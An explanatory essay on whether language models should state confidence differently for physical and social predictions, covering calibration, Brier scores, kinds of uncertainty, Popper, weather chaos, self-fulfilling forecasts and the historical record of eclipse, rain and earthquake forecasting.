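# Should language models signal uncertainty differently for physical predictions than for social ones?

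## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and people now ask language models about future events. A model's stated confidence is the degree of certainty it expresses in an answer, as a number or in words. Should it differ between predictions about natural processes (physical predictions) and predictions about what people and institutions will do (social predictions)? The answer depends first on what stated confidence means and how it can be checked.

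In early December 2026, a user might ask a model when the next total solar eclipse is, how warm it will get in Chicago the next day, and who will win an election in which two candidates are almost level in the polls.

The eclipse question can be answered without hedging. NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* lists a total eclipse on 2 August 2027, with its maximum at 10:07 Universal Time and a central duration of 6 minutes 23 seconds. ESA's *Total solar eclipse 2 August 2027 Global map* (2026) shows where people will see it, from southern Spain across northern Africa to the Arabian Peninsula. A model that gives the date and adds "probably" understates what astronomers know. For Chicago, a good answer is a temperature with a margin, such as 3 °C with an 80% chance of being within two degrees. The 80% means that the high falls within that margin on four out of five such days. For the election, a good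 answer names the favourite and gives a probability of something like 60%, meaning that in many similar races, the favourite won about six in ten. Only a long run of such forecasts can be evidence against that claim, so a loss by this favourite would not refute it.

Two of these questions are physical, but one of them, the temperature, needs a probability just as the election does. Scoring therefore has to separate a question's subject from its predictability.

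### Reading a model's confidence

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt asking for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 publications on confidence expressed in language and found that 61% of the methods used numbers.

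In ordinary conversation a model is more likely to use a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. To score hedges, researchers assign probabilities to them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a ten-step scale, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), and asks it to pick a phrase. On this scale, "Likely" means 60 to 70%. Hedges in free text have no stated probabilities, and according to studies cited by Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A hedge's score always depends partly on the probabilities the researcher chose.

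A third source of confidence is the set of probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each candidate token before it picks one. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer, suitably averaged, give a confidence score that the model never wrote down. This score depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each model's answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. They ran five open models on four question sets, and in 8 of the 20 combinations the change of context reversed whether the token score or the stated number was better calibrated. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out a further difficulty with models that reason at length before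 answering. The probability of the answer token is conditional on that reasoning, so it cannot show how uncertain the model was beforehand.

Token probabilities are becoming unavailable for most leading models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, among closed models, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. When Do Rosario and Atef (2026) requested them from the newer GPT-6 Astra in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, the interface rejected the request. Hsiao also found that on recent GPT models a carefully prompted stated number had become a more robust signal than token probabilities, though the task was grading text, not forecasting.

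The remaining method, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should return stable answers, but also notes that a stable answer can be wrong. A more serious problem directly affects predictions about elections and eclipses, but explaining it requires a distinction first.

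### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty would remain no matter how much anyone learned. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no additional context or training data would support a better forecast than 50%. This is uncertainty in the world, or aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty in the forecaster, or epistemic uncertainty, could be removed by more knowledge or more computation. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the two kinds. When a model gives the wrong date for an eclipse, the problem is only epistemic.

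Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on what information is considered available. A die roll is pure chance to someone watching the table, but *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the roll would be deterministic if one could measure every relevant physical quantity. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into a test. In one of its simulated worlds, a fixed rule decides whether an invented company defaults on its debts, using eight factors about the company, its sector, the business cycle and a random adjustment. The model reads a memo about the company. If the memo leaves out the cash buffer, the best possible forecast gets worse, but a reader with the fuller memo would not share that uncertainty. The random adjustment appears in no memo, so it is effectively chance for every reader, even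 though the simulation contains its value.

These two kinds do not quite cover all uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not due to chance and yet remains however much more data of the same sort is collected, while a single observation of a different sort removes it. A bias shared by all pollsters would create this kind of uncertainty. Ten thousand more interviews by the same method would not reduce it, but the vote count would remove it.

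Now the catch about repeated answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write a model's total uncertainty as a sum:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p\* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's. The entropy H(p\*) measures how spread out the true distribution is, which is uncertainty in the world. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, which is uncertainty in the forecaster. Suppose repeated sampling splits a model's answers evenly between two options. If the question concerns a fair coin, the first term is log 2, about 0.69, and the second is zero because the model's distribution matches the true one. If the question is whether a total eclipse will occur on 2 August 2027, the first term is zero and the second is 0.69. Tomov and colleagues prove that, in general, no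 function of the model's answer distribution alone can separate the two cases. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, the methods they tried fell to near-random performance at detecting the second kind of uncertainty.

So we need outcomes, not just a model's answers, to tell whether it hedges on an election because the race is close or because it has little information about the race.

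### Calibration and the recalibration slope

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that 35 of 50 forecasts at 70% come true. Researchers have to check this over groups of forecasts because, as Dai and colleagues stress, a real question has only one outcome, which can't be used to determine the probability behind it. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. They find the gap between the average confidence and the share that came true in each bin, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts per bin. If seven of ten forecasts at 90% come true and six of ten at 60% do, the error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

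Calibration estimates from small samples are noisy. If the favourite's true chance is 60% in each of 100 independent elections, the number of favourites who win has a standard deviation of about five, so even a perfect forecaster will often show a gap of several percentage points between stated confidence and the share of favourites who win. Dai and colleagues know the exact probabilities in their worlds. When they fed these into a calibration test that works by subgroups, the estimated error was above zero at every sample size they tried.

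Expected calibration error also hides the direction of the fault. A regression supplies it:

logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(p)

where p is the stated probability, P(yes) is the probability that the event actually happens given that forecast, and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds. The intercept a picks up a general tilt towards yes or no. With a = 0.4, events forecast at 50% happen about 60% of the time. The recalibration slope b is easiest to read as a power on the odds. With a = 0 and b = 2, a forecast of 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, corresponds to real odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The forecasts sit too close to 50%, and the forecaster is underconfident. With b = 0.5 the same arithmetic runs backwards: a stated 90% is worth only 75%, and the forecasts are too extreme. At a = 0 and b = 1 they need no correction.

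Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, applied the regression to prediction markets, where traders exchange contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and read the price as a probability. For political contracts a week before the outcome, the slope was 1.83. Ignoring the intercept, a price of 70 cents at that slope corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Le warns that the slope has a clear interpretation only when the intercept is near zero.

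### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Its main virtue appears when one asks what a forecaster should report. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is

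q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q. If a forecaster believes a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.40 for reporting 100%. This score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The logarithmic score, which is the negative log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is improper, because a forecaster with a belief of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. Developers can also train models on these scores, so the choice matters beyond evaluation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that training a model to minimise the squared error between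 its stated confidence and its correctness applies a proper scoring rule to a number expressed in language.

The second term, q(1 − q), is the lowest expected score for the question. If 60% is the best forecast that available knowledge supports for that election, the minimum is 0.24, whereas for an eclipse question it can be zero. Raw Brier scores from different subjects are therefore not comparable, and a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

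The usual baseline is the base-rate forecast, which gives every question in a set the same probability, equal to the share that turned out yes. If 30% did, its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement on that baseline, 1 − (model's Brier score / base-rate Brier score). *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news or search. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, scored 0.183 where the base-rate forecast scored 0.216, which is a skill of 1 − 0.183/0.216 = 0.15. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, a skill of −0.08, which is worse than the base-rate forecast. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and the base-rate forecast alone achieves about half of Opus's improvement on that score.

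### Two hundred questions

The meteorologist's tool for taking a Brier score apart is the Murphy decomposition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its forecasts that came true. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it measures how far the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, so it depends only on the question set.

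Suppose a model faces 100 questions on whether an eclipse will occur as astronomers have calculated and 100 on whether the favourite will win an election. All 100 eclipses occur as calculated, and 60 of the favourites win. That makes 160 of 200 events, or 80%, so uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for every forecaster.

| Eclipses / elections | Expected calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
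|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 90% / 70% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

A model that gives 80% to all 200 questions is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't distinguish eclipses from elections, and its Brier score of 0.16 is the same as the base-rate forecast's. A model that gives 100% to the eclipses and 60% to the elections is just as well calibrated and scores 0.12. The difference of 0.04 is resolution, the average squared distance between each group's share and the overall share. Eclipses are 0.2 above the overall share and elections are 0.2 below, and 0.2² = 0.04. Anyone who looked only at calibration over the mixed set would rate these two models equal and would prefer the first to the model in the last row. That model is underconfident about eclipses and overconfident about elections,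 but it has a better Brier score than the first because it gives eclipses higher confidence than elections.

The recalibration slope does not fix the comparison. If a model always gives 80%, logit(p) never varies, so the regression cannot estimate a slope. If forecasts do vary, a slope above 1 on one subject and below 1 on another can produce a pooled slope near 1. Le criticizes pooling prediction markets across subjects for the same reason.

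Requiring calibration within each subject exposes the constant 80%, which is 20 points too low on eclipses and 20 points too high on elections. Dai and colleagues use a formal version, multicalibration, which requires stated confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list. But the list has to contain the right groups, and splitting the set brings back the problem of comparing easy questions with hard ones. On the elections alone, giving 60% every time is the base-rate forecast, which has a skill of zero. To score higher, a model would have to distinguish the favourites more likely to win from those less likely to. On the eclipses alone, the base-rate forecast already scores a perfect 0, so no model can improve on it, and the skill score is undefined because it divides by zero.

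## Arguments about why some events are more predictable than others

Nobody can predict the date of the next revolution the way astronomers can predict the date of the next total solar eclipse. The philosopher Karl Popper discussed this contrast in *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, an address he reprinted in 1963. He was attacking historicism, and Marxism in particular. Historicism is the doctrine that history has a course social scientists could predict. A historicist reasons that since Babylonian astrologers could predict eclipses, a social scientist in 1780 who knew even half as much about society as the astrologers knew about astronomy should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

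### Isolated, stationary and recurrent systems

Popper replied that most scientific predictions are conditional. For example, if a government controls prices during a shortage and punishes nobody for breaking the rules, a black market will develop. To predict unconditionally that one will develop, a forecaster must also know that those conditions hold. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever knows that the conditions for a rash hold, and so can predict it. A long-range prediction requires the conditions to keep holding for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought such predictions were possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", meaning that nothing outside interferes with the system, its make-up stays the same, and it keeps returning to similar states.

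The solar system is predictable because it is isolated, stable and repetitive. It is far from other stars, and its large bodies change too little over a few centuries to affect predictions. The Sun, Moon and Earth also return to nearly the same alignment about every 18 years, so Babylonian observers could predict eclipses from long records without a theory of gravity.

But Popper thought that such systems were rare in nature too. He gave the life cycles of organisms as another example, and denied that any law lets biologists predict the course of evolution. His argument therefore distinguishes between kinds of systems, not between nature and society. It also concerns statements of the form "Y will take place". A forecast that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning is not a statement of that form, so Popper's argument doesn't show that probabilities for elections must be poor.

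Popper's second argument applies specifically to society. The growth of knowledge affects the course of history, and no society can scientifically predict its own future discoveries, because predicting them would mean it had already made them. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of the economy in 2080, but it has very little bearing on a forecast of next month's election.

### Chaos and the two-week limit

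The weather obeys known physical laws, but nobody can predict whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day three months from now. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is no better than a description of typical weather for the season. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere.

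Forecasts have a fixed limit because small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measuring the starting state extends the forecast by less than the one before. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect. In the two physics-based models it examines, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. If errors instead doubled every five days whatever their size, there would be no fixed limit. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would add 5 × log₂10, or about 17 days, and the next tenfold improvement would add another 17.

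In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two modern global models to estimate how far ahead such weather can be forecast. They found that cutting the initial errors to a tenth of their present size would extend forecasts by five days at best. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends this result against two critics of the method. In Penn State's announcement of the study, coauthor Kerry Emanuel put the limit at around two weeks.

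Vonich and Hakim dispute that limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make its forecasts match the weather that followed as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and in a subset of 61 cases, computed with higher numerical precision, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The method requires knowing the outcome, and whether anyone could find such starting conditions in advance is an open question. The adjusted conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its error fell by 21% at most, so a good part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws.

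The absence of fast error growth in an AI weather model is weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no butterfly effect in any of the AI weather models they trained, and they attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time is skilful for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, errors grow more like those in a physics-based model, and forecasts are skilful for only 2.0 days.

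Whatever the exact limit, predictability varies enormously within weather forecasting. A forecast of tomorrow's high should have a margin of a couple of degrees. For a day three months away, the best forecast is close to the historical spread of highs for that date. That range is wide, but a forecaster can be quite sure it is right.

### Elections, deaths and unemployment

Elections do worse on Popper's tests. A war abroad or a scandal can move votes, so the system isn't isolated. The parties and the electorate change, so it isn't stationary. Elections recur, though usually with different candidates. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating human behaviour, concludes that no lasting pattern lets a forecaster work out who will win an election, because each result reflects the choices of one set of people at one moment.

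The same paper describes mortality as a human subject with very stable regularities. In 1662 John Graunt used London's weekly bills of mortality to draw up the first life table based on data. He saw that nobody could predict an individual death but that total deaths followed a regular pattern, and from 1762 a life insurance industry was built on that regularity.

Even for elections, the claim about particular moments is too strong. Gelman and King argue in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* that political scientists can predict the results of these elections. They also note that Michael Dukakis led the polls by 17 points at one stage of the 1988 campaign and lost by 8. The polls during a campaign may be harder to predict than the final vote.

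"Society" is too coarse a category for judging predictability. *Revisiting Popper* (2009), a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes history and society as too varied and contingent for systematic prediction. Another post on the blog, *Predictions*, allows for probabilistic forecasts of whether unemployment in Michigan will pass 10% within six months, but expresses doubt that social scientists can say whether China will become more democratic within twenty years. Both questions are about people, but a stable trend has far less time to break in six months than in twenty years.

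### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions can change the outcomes they describe, a difficulty that seems special to human affairs. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors come to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They withdraw their money, and the bank fails. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records that Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for predictions that affect their own outcome.

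In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). If he was right, better economic theory could not make such forecasts accurate.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that this does not follow. A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of turnout among a candidate's supporters, and a high forecast encourages more of them to vote:

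turnout = 0.30 + 0.5 × forecast

If publishing a turnout forecast of x produces a turnout of 0.30 + 0.5x, a forecast of 50% produces a turnout of 55%. Publishing 55% instead raises turnout to 57.5%. Only a forecast of 60% comes true, because x = 0.60 is the only solution to x = 0.30 + 0.5x. Mathematicians call this solution a fixed point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the general proof uses a square with the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 100%, and the outcome up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere. So if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast would come true if published.

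Some events may have more than one forecast that would come true if people believed it. In Merton's example, a bank survives if depositors expect it to survive and fails if they expect it to fail. Either forecast can come true, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between them.

Even when a fixed point exists, repeated revision may not reach it. In the turnout example, each revision halves the remaining error, so a pollster who keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast approaches 60% without knowing the formula. But suppose high forecasts make supporters complacent, so that turnout is 1.50 − 1.5 × forecast. Again only a forecast of 60% comes true, but a first forecast of 50% leads to 75%, then 37.5%, then about 94%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which repeated revision is sure to converge. For a single-number forecast judged by squared error, the condition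 is that the outcome moves by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast.

Critics have challenged both of the proof's assumptions. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors, including Henshel, think that real social responses aren't smooth and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know the response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. In his model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe it, provided that a correct unpublished forecast is possible. When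 everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle.

The smoothness assumption is unnecessary. Perdomo and colleagues founded the modern study of such feedback in machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes. If a small change in the forecast can make the outcome's probability jump, the forecaster may have to randomise. In his example, an event's true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast matches the true probability, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly above it is right on average.

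The calibrated forecast is also useless. Its Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for guessing a coin toss, and is the worst available in this case. The forecaster could have made the event more predictable by publishing a different forecast. Publishing 0%, for example, would make the event happen only 1% of the time and give a score of 0.01.

Proper scoring rules fail here too. Apply the turnout formula to a probability, and suppose that a bank's chance of failing is 0.30 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that a well-known forecaster publishes. The honest forecast is 60%, since it is the only one that matches the chance it creates. The expected Brier score for publishing p is

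(0.30 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.70 − 0.5p)p² = 0.30 − 0.1p

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, falls as the announced probability of failure, p, rises, so the forecaster does best by announcing that the bank is certain to fail. The honest forecast of 60% scores 0.24, while announcing 100% scores 0.20 and raises the chance of failure to 80%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs rules that avoid it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it is announced. No scoring rule can do this when there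 are more than two possible outcomes.

Some predictions about people can't affect their outcomes, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) asserts that all of them do. Once the polls have closed, no forecast changes the count. Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no influence. A language model's answer to one user is close to private, but the same answer given to millions would be closer to a published poll. Forecasts of natural processes can also alter them where people can act on those processes. Perdomo observes that climate forecasts shape policies, which then affect the weather. Merton's example of a comet avoids this problem because nobody can move a comet.

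### Subject and predictability

The table below gives one example for each combination of subject and predictability. A safe seat is a constituency that one party regularly wins by a large margin.

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Date of the next total solar eclipse | Date of the next large earthquake on a fault |
| Social | Winner of a safe seat | Winner of a close race |

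A model that based its confidence on whether a prediction was physical or social would get two of the four cases wrong. It would hedge unnecessarily about who will win the safe seat and sound sure about the date of an earthquake, which seismologists cannot predict.

Predictability also depends on the question asked. Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake about once in 150 years, with no pattern in the timing. A model should say that it can't predict the date of the next one, but if asked whether it will come next month, it should say "almost certainly not", since the chance is about 1 in 1,800. The timing is no more predictable in the second case, but the earthquake is so rare that the model can be very confident about any particular month.

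These arguments concern what a well-informed forecaster could know, and a language model may know less. A model asked for the date of the next total eclipse may recall the date of a different one, or make an arithmetic error when calculating it. Because the user is relying on the model's answer, the model's stated confidence should be the chance that this answer is right. If it gets such dates right nine times out of ten, it should state 90% confidence, even though an almanac would justify more.

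Poor recall matters less when the event itself is uncertain. Suppose the same model has a 90% chance of correctly recalling which of two candidates leads in the polls, and such leaders win 60% of the time. If its recall is wrong, it names the trailing candidate, who still has a 40% chance of winning. The probability that the named candidate wins is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Unreliable recall lowers confidence by ten percentage points for the eclipse but only two for the election. A model without access to an almanac could reasonably have less confidence in an eclipse date than in the winner of a safe seat.

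### Do the two kinds of uncertainty hold up?

The eclipse example relies on separating uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the forecaster. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position* (2025) that this distinction does not hold for language models.

Arguments about why some events are more predictable than others start with conflicting definitions of uncertainty. When officials have counted the votes in an election but not yet announced the winner, a forecaster has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses: a given candidate's victory is certain, or it is impossible. Some researchers measure the forecaster's uncertainty by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, which puts it at its maximum. Others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it near its minimum.

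Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and colleagues, who found that estimates of the two rose and fell almost together across a wide range of methods, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This suggests that the estimates are probably measuring the same thing.

Kirchhof and colleagues' objection specific to chatbots is that a chatbot can ask questions and look things up. If a user asks who will win "the election" without saying which one, the model's uncertainty is large, but asking the user would remove much of it. At any fixed point in the conversation, the model cannot remove the uncertainty left by the information it has so far, so that uncertainty looks like uncertainty in the world. If the model can ask one more question or run one more search, the same uncertainty looks like uncertainty in the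 forecaster. Kirchhof and colleagues follow the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who regarded the choice between these two labels as the modeller's way of telling others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

This is a strong objection to any system that reports the two kinds of uncertainty as separate numbers. It is weaker against the distinction itself, which Kirchhof and colleagues accept as a rough way to communicate, provided that researchers define their terms. Once someone specifies which sources a model may consult and by when, one can ask how much those sources would reduce its uncertainty. An almanac would remove nearly all doubt about the eclipse date. For a close race, another poll would help a little, but most of the doubt would remain until the votes were counted.

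### Should the subject affect how a model states its confidence?

The simplest policy is to use one probability scale for everything, so that 60% means the same thing for rain as for an election win. People need this consistency to make decisions. For example, insurance that costs $100 and covers a $1,000 loss pays off on average whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%, whether the threat is hail or a strike. A model using a single scale can still be far more confident about eclipses than about close elections, because it can give them different probabilities without a separate rule for each subject.

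A number alone doesn't show whether the user could reduce the uncertainty, though. A model might give 50% to a coin toss and 50% to a vote in parliament that it has no information about. The user can't improve the forecast for the coin but could learn a lot about the vote in five minutes. Kirchhof and colleagues also worry that people trust an answer blindly once the number is high enough, as some participants in user testing reported doing. They still prefer numbers when the reader is another program, which can compare the number with a threshold.

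One proposal is that a model should tell human readers which outcomes are possible, why it is unsure between them and what would reduce the uncertainty. For a prediction, the model would give a probability and state what it rests on and what would change it, much like the two-part scales that some official bodies use. A model might give 90% for an eclipse date, say that it is answering from memory and add that an almanac would settle the question. For an election it might give 60%, cite a narrow polling lead and add that almost nothing except the vote count would settle the question. Both answers use the same probability scale, and the user can judge from the explanation whether it is worth looking further.

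Nobody can score the explanation as they can score the number. The election result does not show whether the model really based its 60% on the polls. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a model may list possibilities that are common in similar training examples but unrelated to its own uncertainty. An explanation can also be too generic to be useful, such as "Unexpected events could change this," which is true of almost any election. A model can do better by saying how its forecast would change, for example that the chance would fall to about 50% if the lead disappeared. Researchers could then tell the model that the lead has disappeared and check whether its forecast changes as it said it would.

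The remaining option is to use more cautious language whenever the subject is social. No source discussed here recommends this for language models. Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasts and the doubts in *Revisiting Popper* could support it, but both concern what social scientists can predict, not how to word a forecast. The best argument for it is probably Popper's requirement that a system be stationary. A good record on past eclipses is excellent evidence about future ones, but a good record on past elections may mislead once parties realign or voters stop answering pollsters, and a model may not detect the change in time. Extra caution would help guard against changes that have not yet shown up in the data.

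But that extra caution makes forecasts for safe seats less accurate. Suppose the usual party wins such seats 98% of the time, and a model gives it 75% because elections are a social subject. The model's expected Brier score rises from about 0.02 to 0.07. If the model keeps the 98% and only adds cautious words, its wording conflicts with its stated probability. If there is evidence that past results have become a poor guide, the model can lower the probability for the affected seats and explain why. Social forecasts can also be too cautious already. In the prediction-market data that Le analysed, prices for political events a week ahead were too close to 50%, so more caution would have made them less accurate.

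## The record of human forecasters on weather and politics

People have published forecasts of eclipses, rain and elections for long enough that their record is a rough guide to how much confidence forecasts of each deserve. The record does not divide neatly into physical successes and social failures.

### Eclipses, rain and earthquakes

Astronomers measure the errors in eclipse tables in seconds. Fred Espenak, who calculated NASA's tables for 2000 BC to AD 3000, writes in *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* that the uncertainty comes mainly from the Earth's rotation and hardly at all from the orbits. Tides slow the rotation, and it also fluctuates over decades in ways that nobody can yet predict. Astronomers calculate an eclipse on a uniform clock and then correct for how far the Earth will have turned. If the correction is wrong, the predicted track of the shadow shifts east or west.

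For the total eclipse of August 2017, NASA's figures used a predicted correction of 70.3 seconds. *Technical note solar eclipse functionality*, from Photo Ephemeris, gives a better value of 68.84 seconds. An error of a second and a half moves the track by less than 700 metres, even at the equator. For the year 2500, EclipseWise, a site with Espenak's later tables, puts the standard error at 612 seconds. That is 2.6 degrees of longitude, or about 280 km at the equator, which is usually more than the width of a total eclipse's track. So a forecaster can state the date of an eclipse in 2500 without hedging, but should hedge on whether a particular town will be in its track.

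Rain is harder to forecast, and forecasters have long given it as a probability. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, summarised American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could do this reliably, which in meteorology means with good calibration.

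Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) ran a much larger check in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. Every evening for two years, they collected rain probabilities from the websites of the National Weather Service and two companies, and compared them with observations at 734 American stations. They collected almost 13 million forecasts, 1.4 million of them from the Weather Service. Each Weather Service forecast covered a 12-hour window up to three days ahead.

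The Weather Service's probabilities were too low on average. In the warm half of the year, its three-day forecasts gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the website, which showed no figure for a 0% chance and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero. Most of the probabilities also failed their calibration test, but the test is strict. With 20,000 forecasts of 30%, the forecasts pass only if the share of rainy days is within about 0.8 percentage points of 30%. That margin assumes the forecasts are independent, but forecasts for neighbouring stations under the same storm are not.

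Miscalibration lowered the Weather Service's skill only slightly. Its skill relative to the base-rate forecast fell from 0.47 one day ahead to 0.33 three days ahead in the cool half of the year, and from 0.36 to 0.22 in the warm half. Almost all of the decline came from lower resolution. Calibration hardly changed with lead time, and Bickel and colleagues see no reason why it should. A forecaster who knows less about Thursday than about Tuesday can stay calibrated by moving Thursday's probability towards the usual frequency of rain.

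One of the companies, CustomWeather, was instead overconfident about rain 14 days ahead, a purely physical event that is very hard to predict at that range. Its cool-season forecasts averaged 30.5%, and it rained on 30.7% of the days, but their skill was −0.27. A constant forecast of 31% would have done much better. The forecasts also varied far more from day to day at 14 days than at six, although forecasts should vary less at longer range.

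Earthquake forecasters have no comparable record of success. No scientists, including those at the US Geological Survey (USGS), have ever predicted the time, place and magnitude of a major earthquake. Some decades ago, a forecast in China based on small tremors and odd animal behaviour led many people to sleep outdoors, which saved them. The next large Chinese earthquake came without any such signs and killed thousands. The USGS spent millions of dollars covering a fault at Parkfield, California, with sensors. Axios' *Why we're decades away from predicting earthquakes* recounts that the earthquake arrived ten years after the predicted date and that the sensors picked up nothing beforehand.

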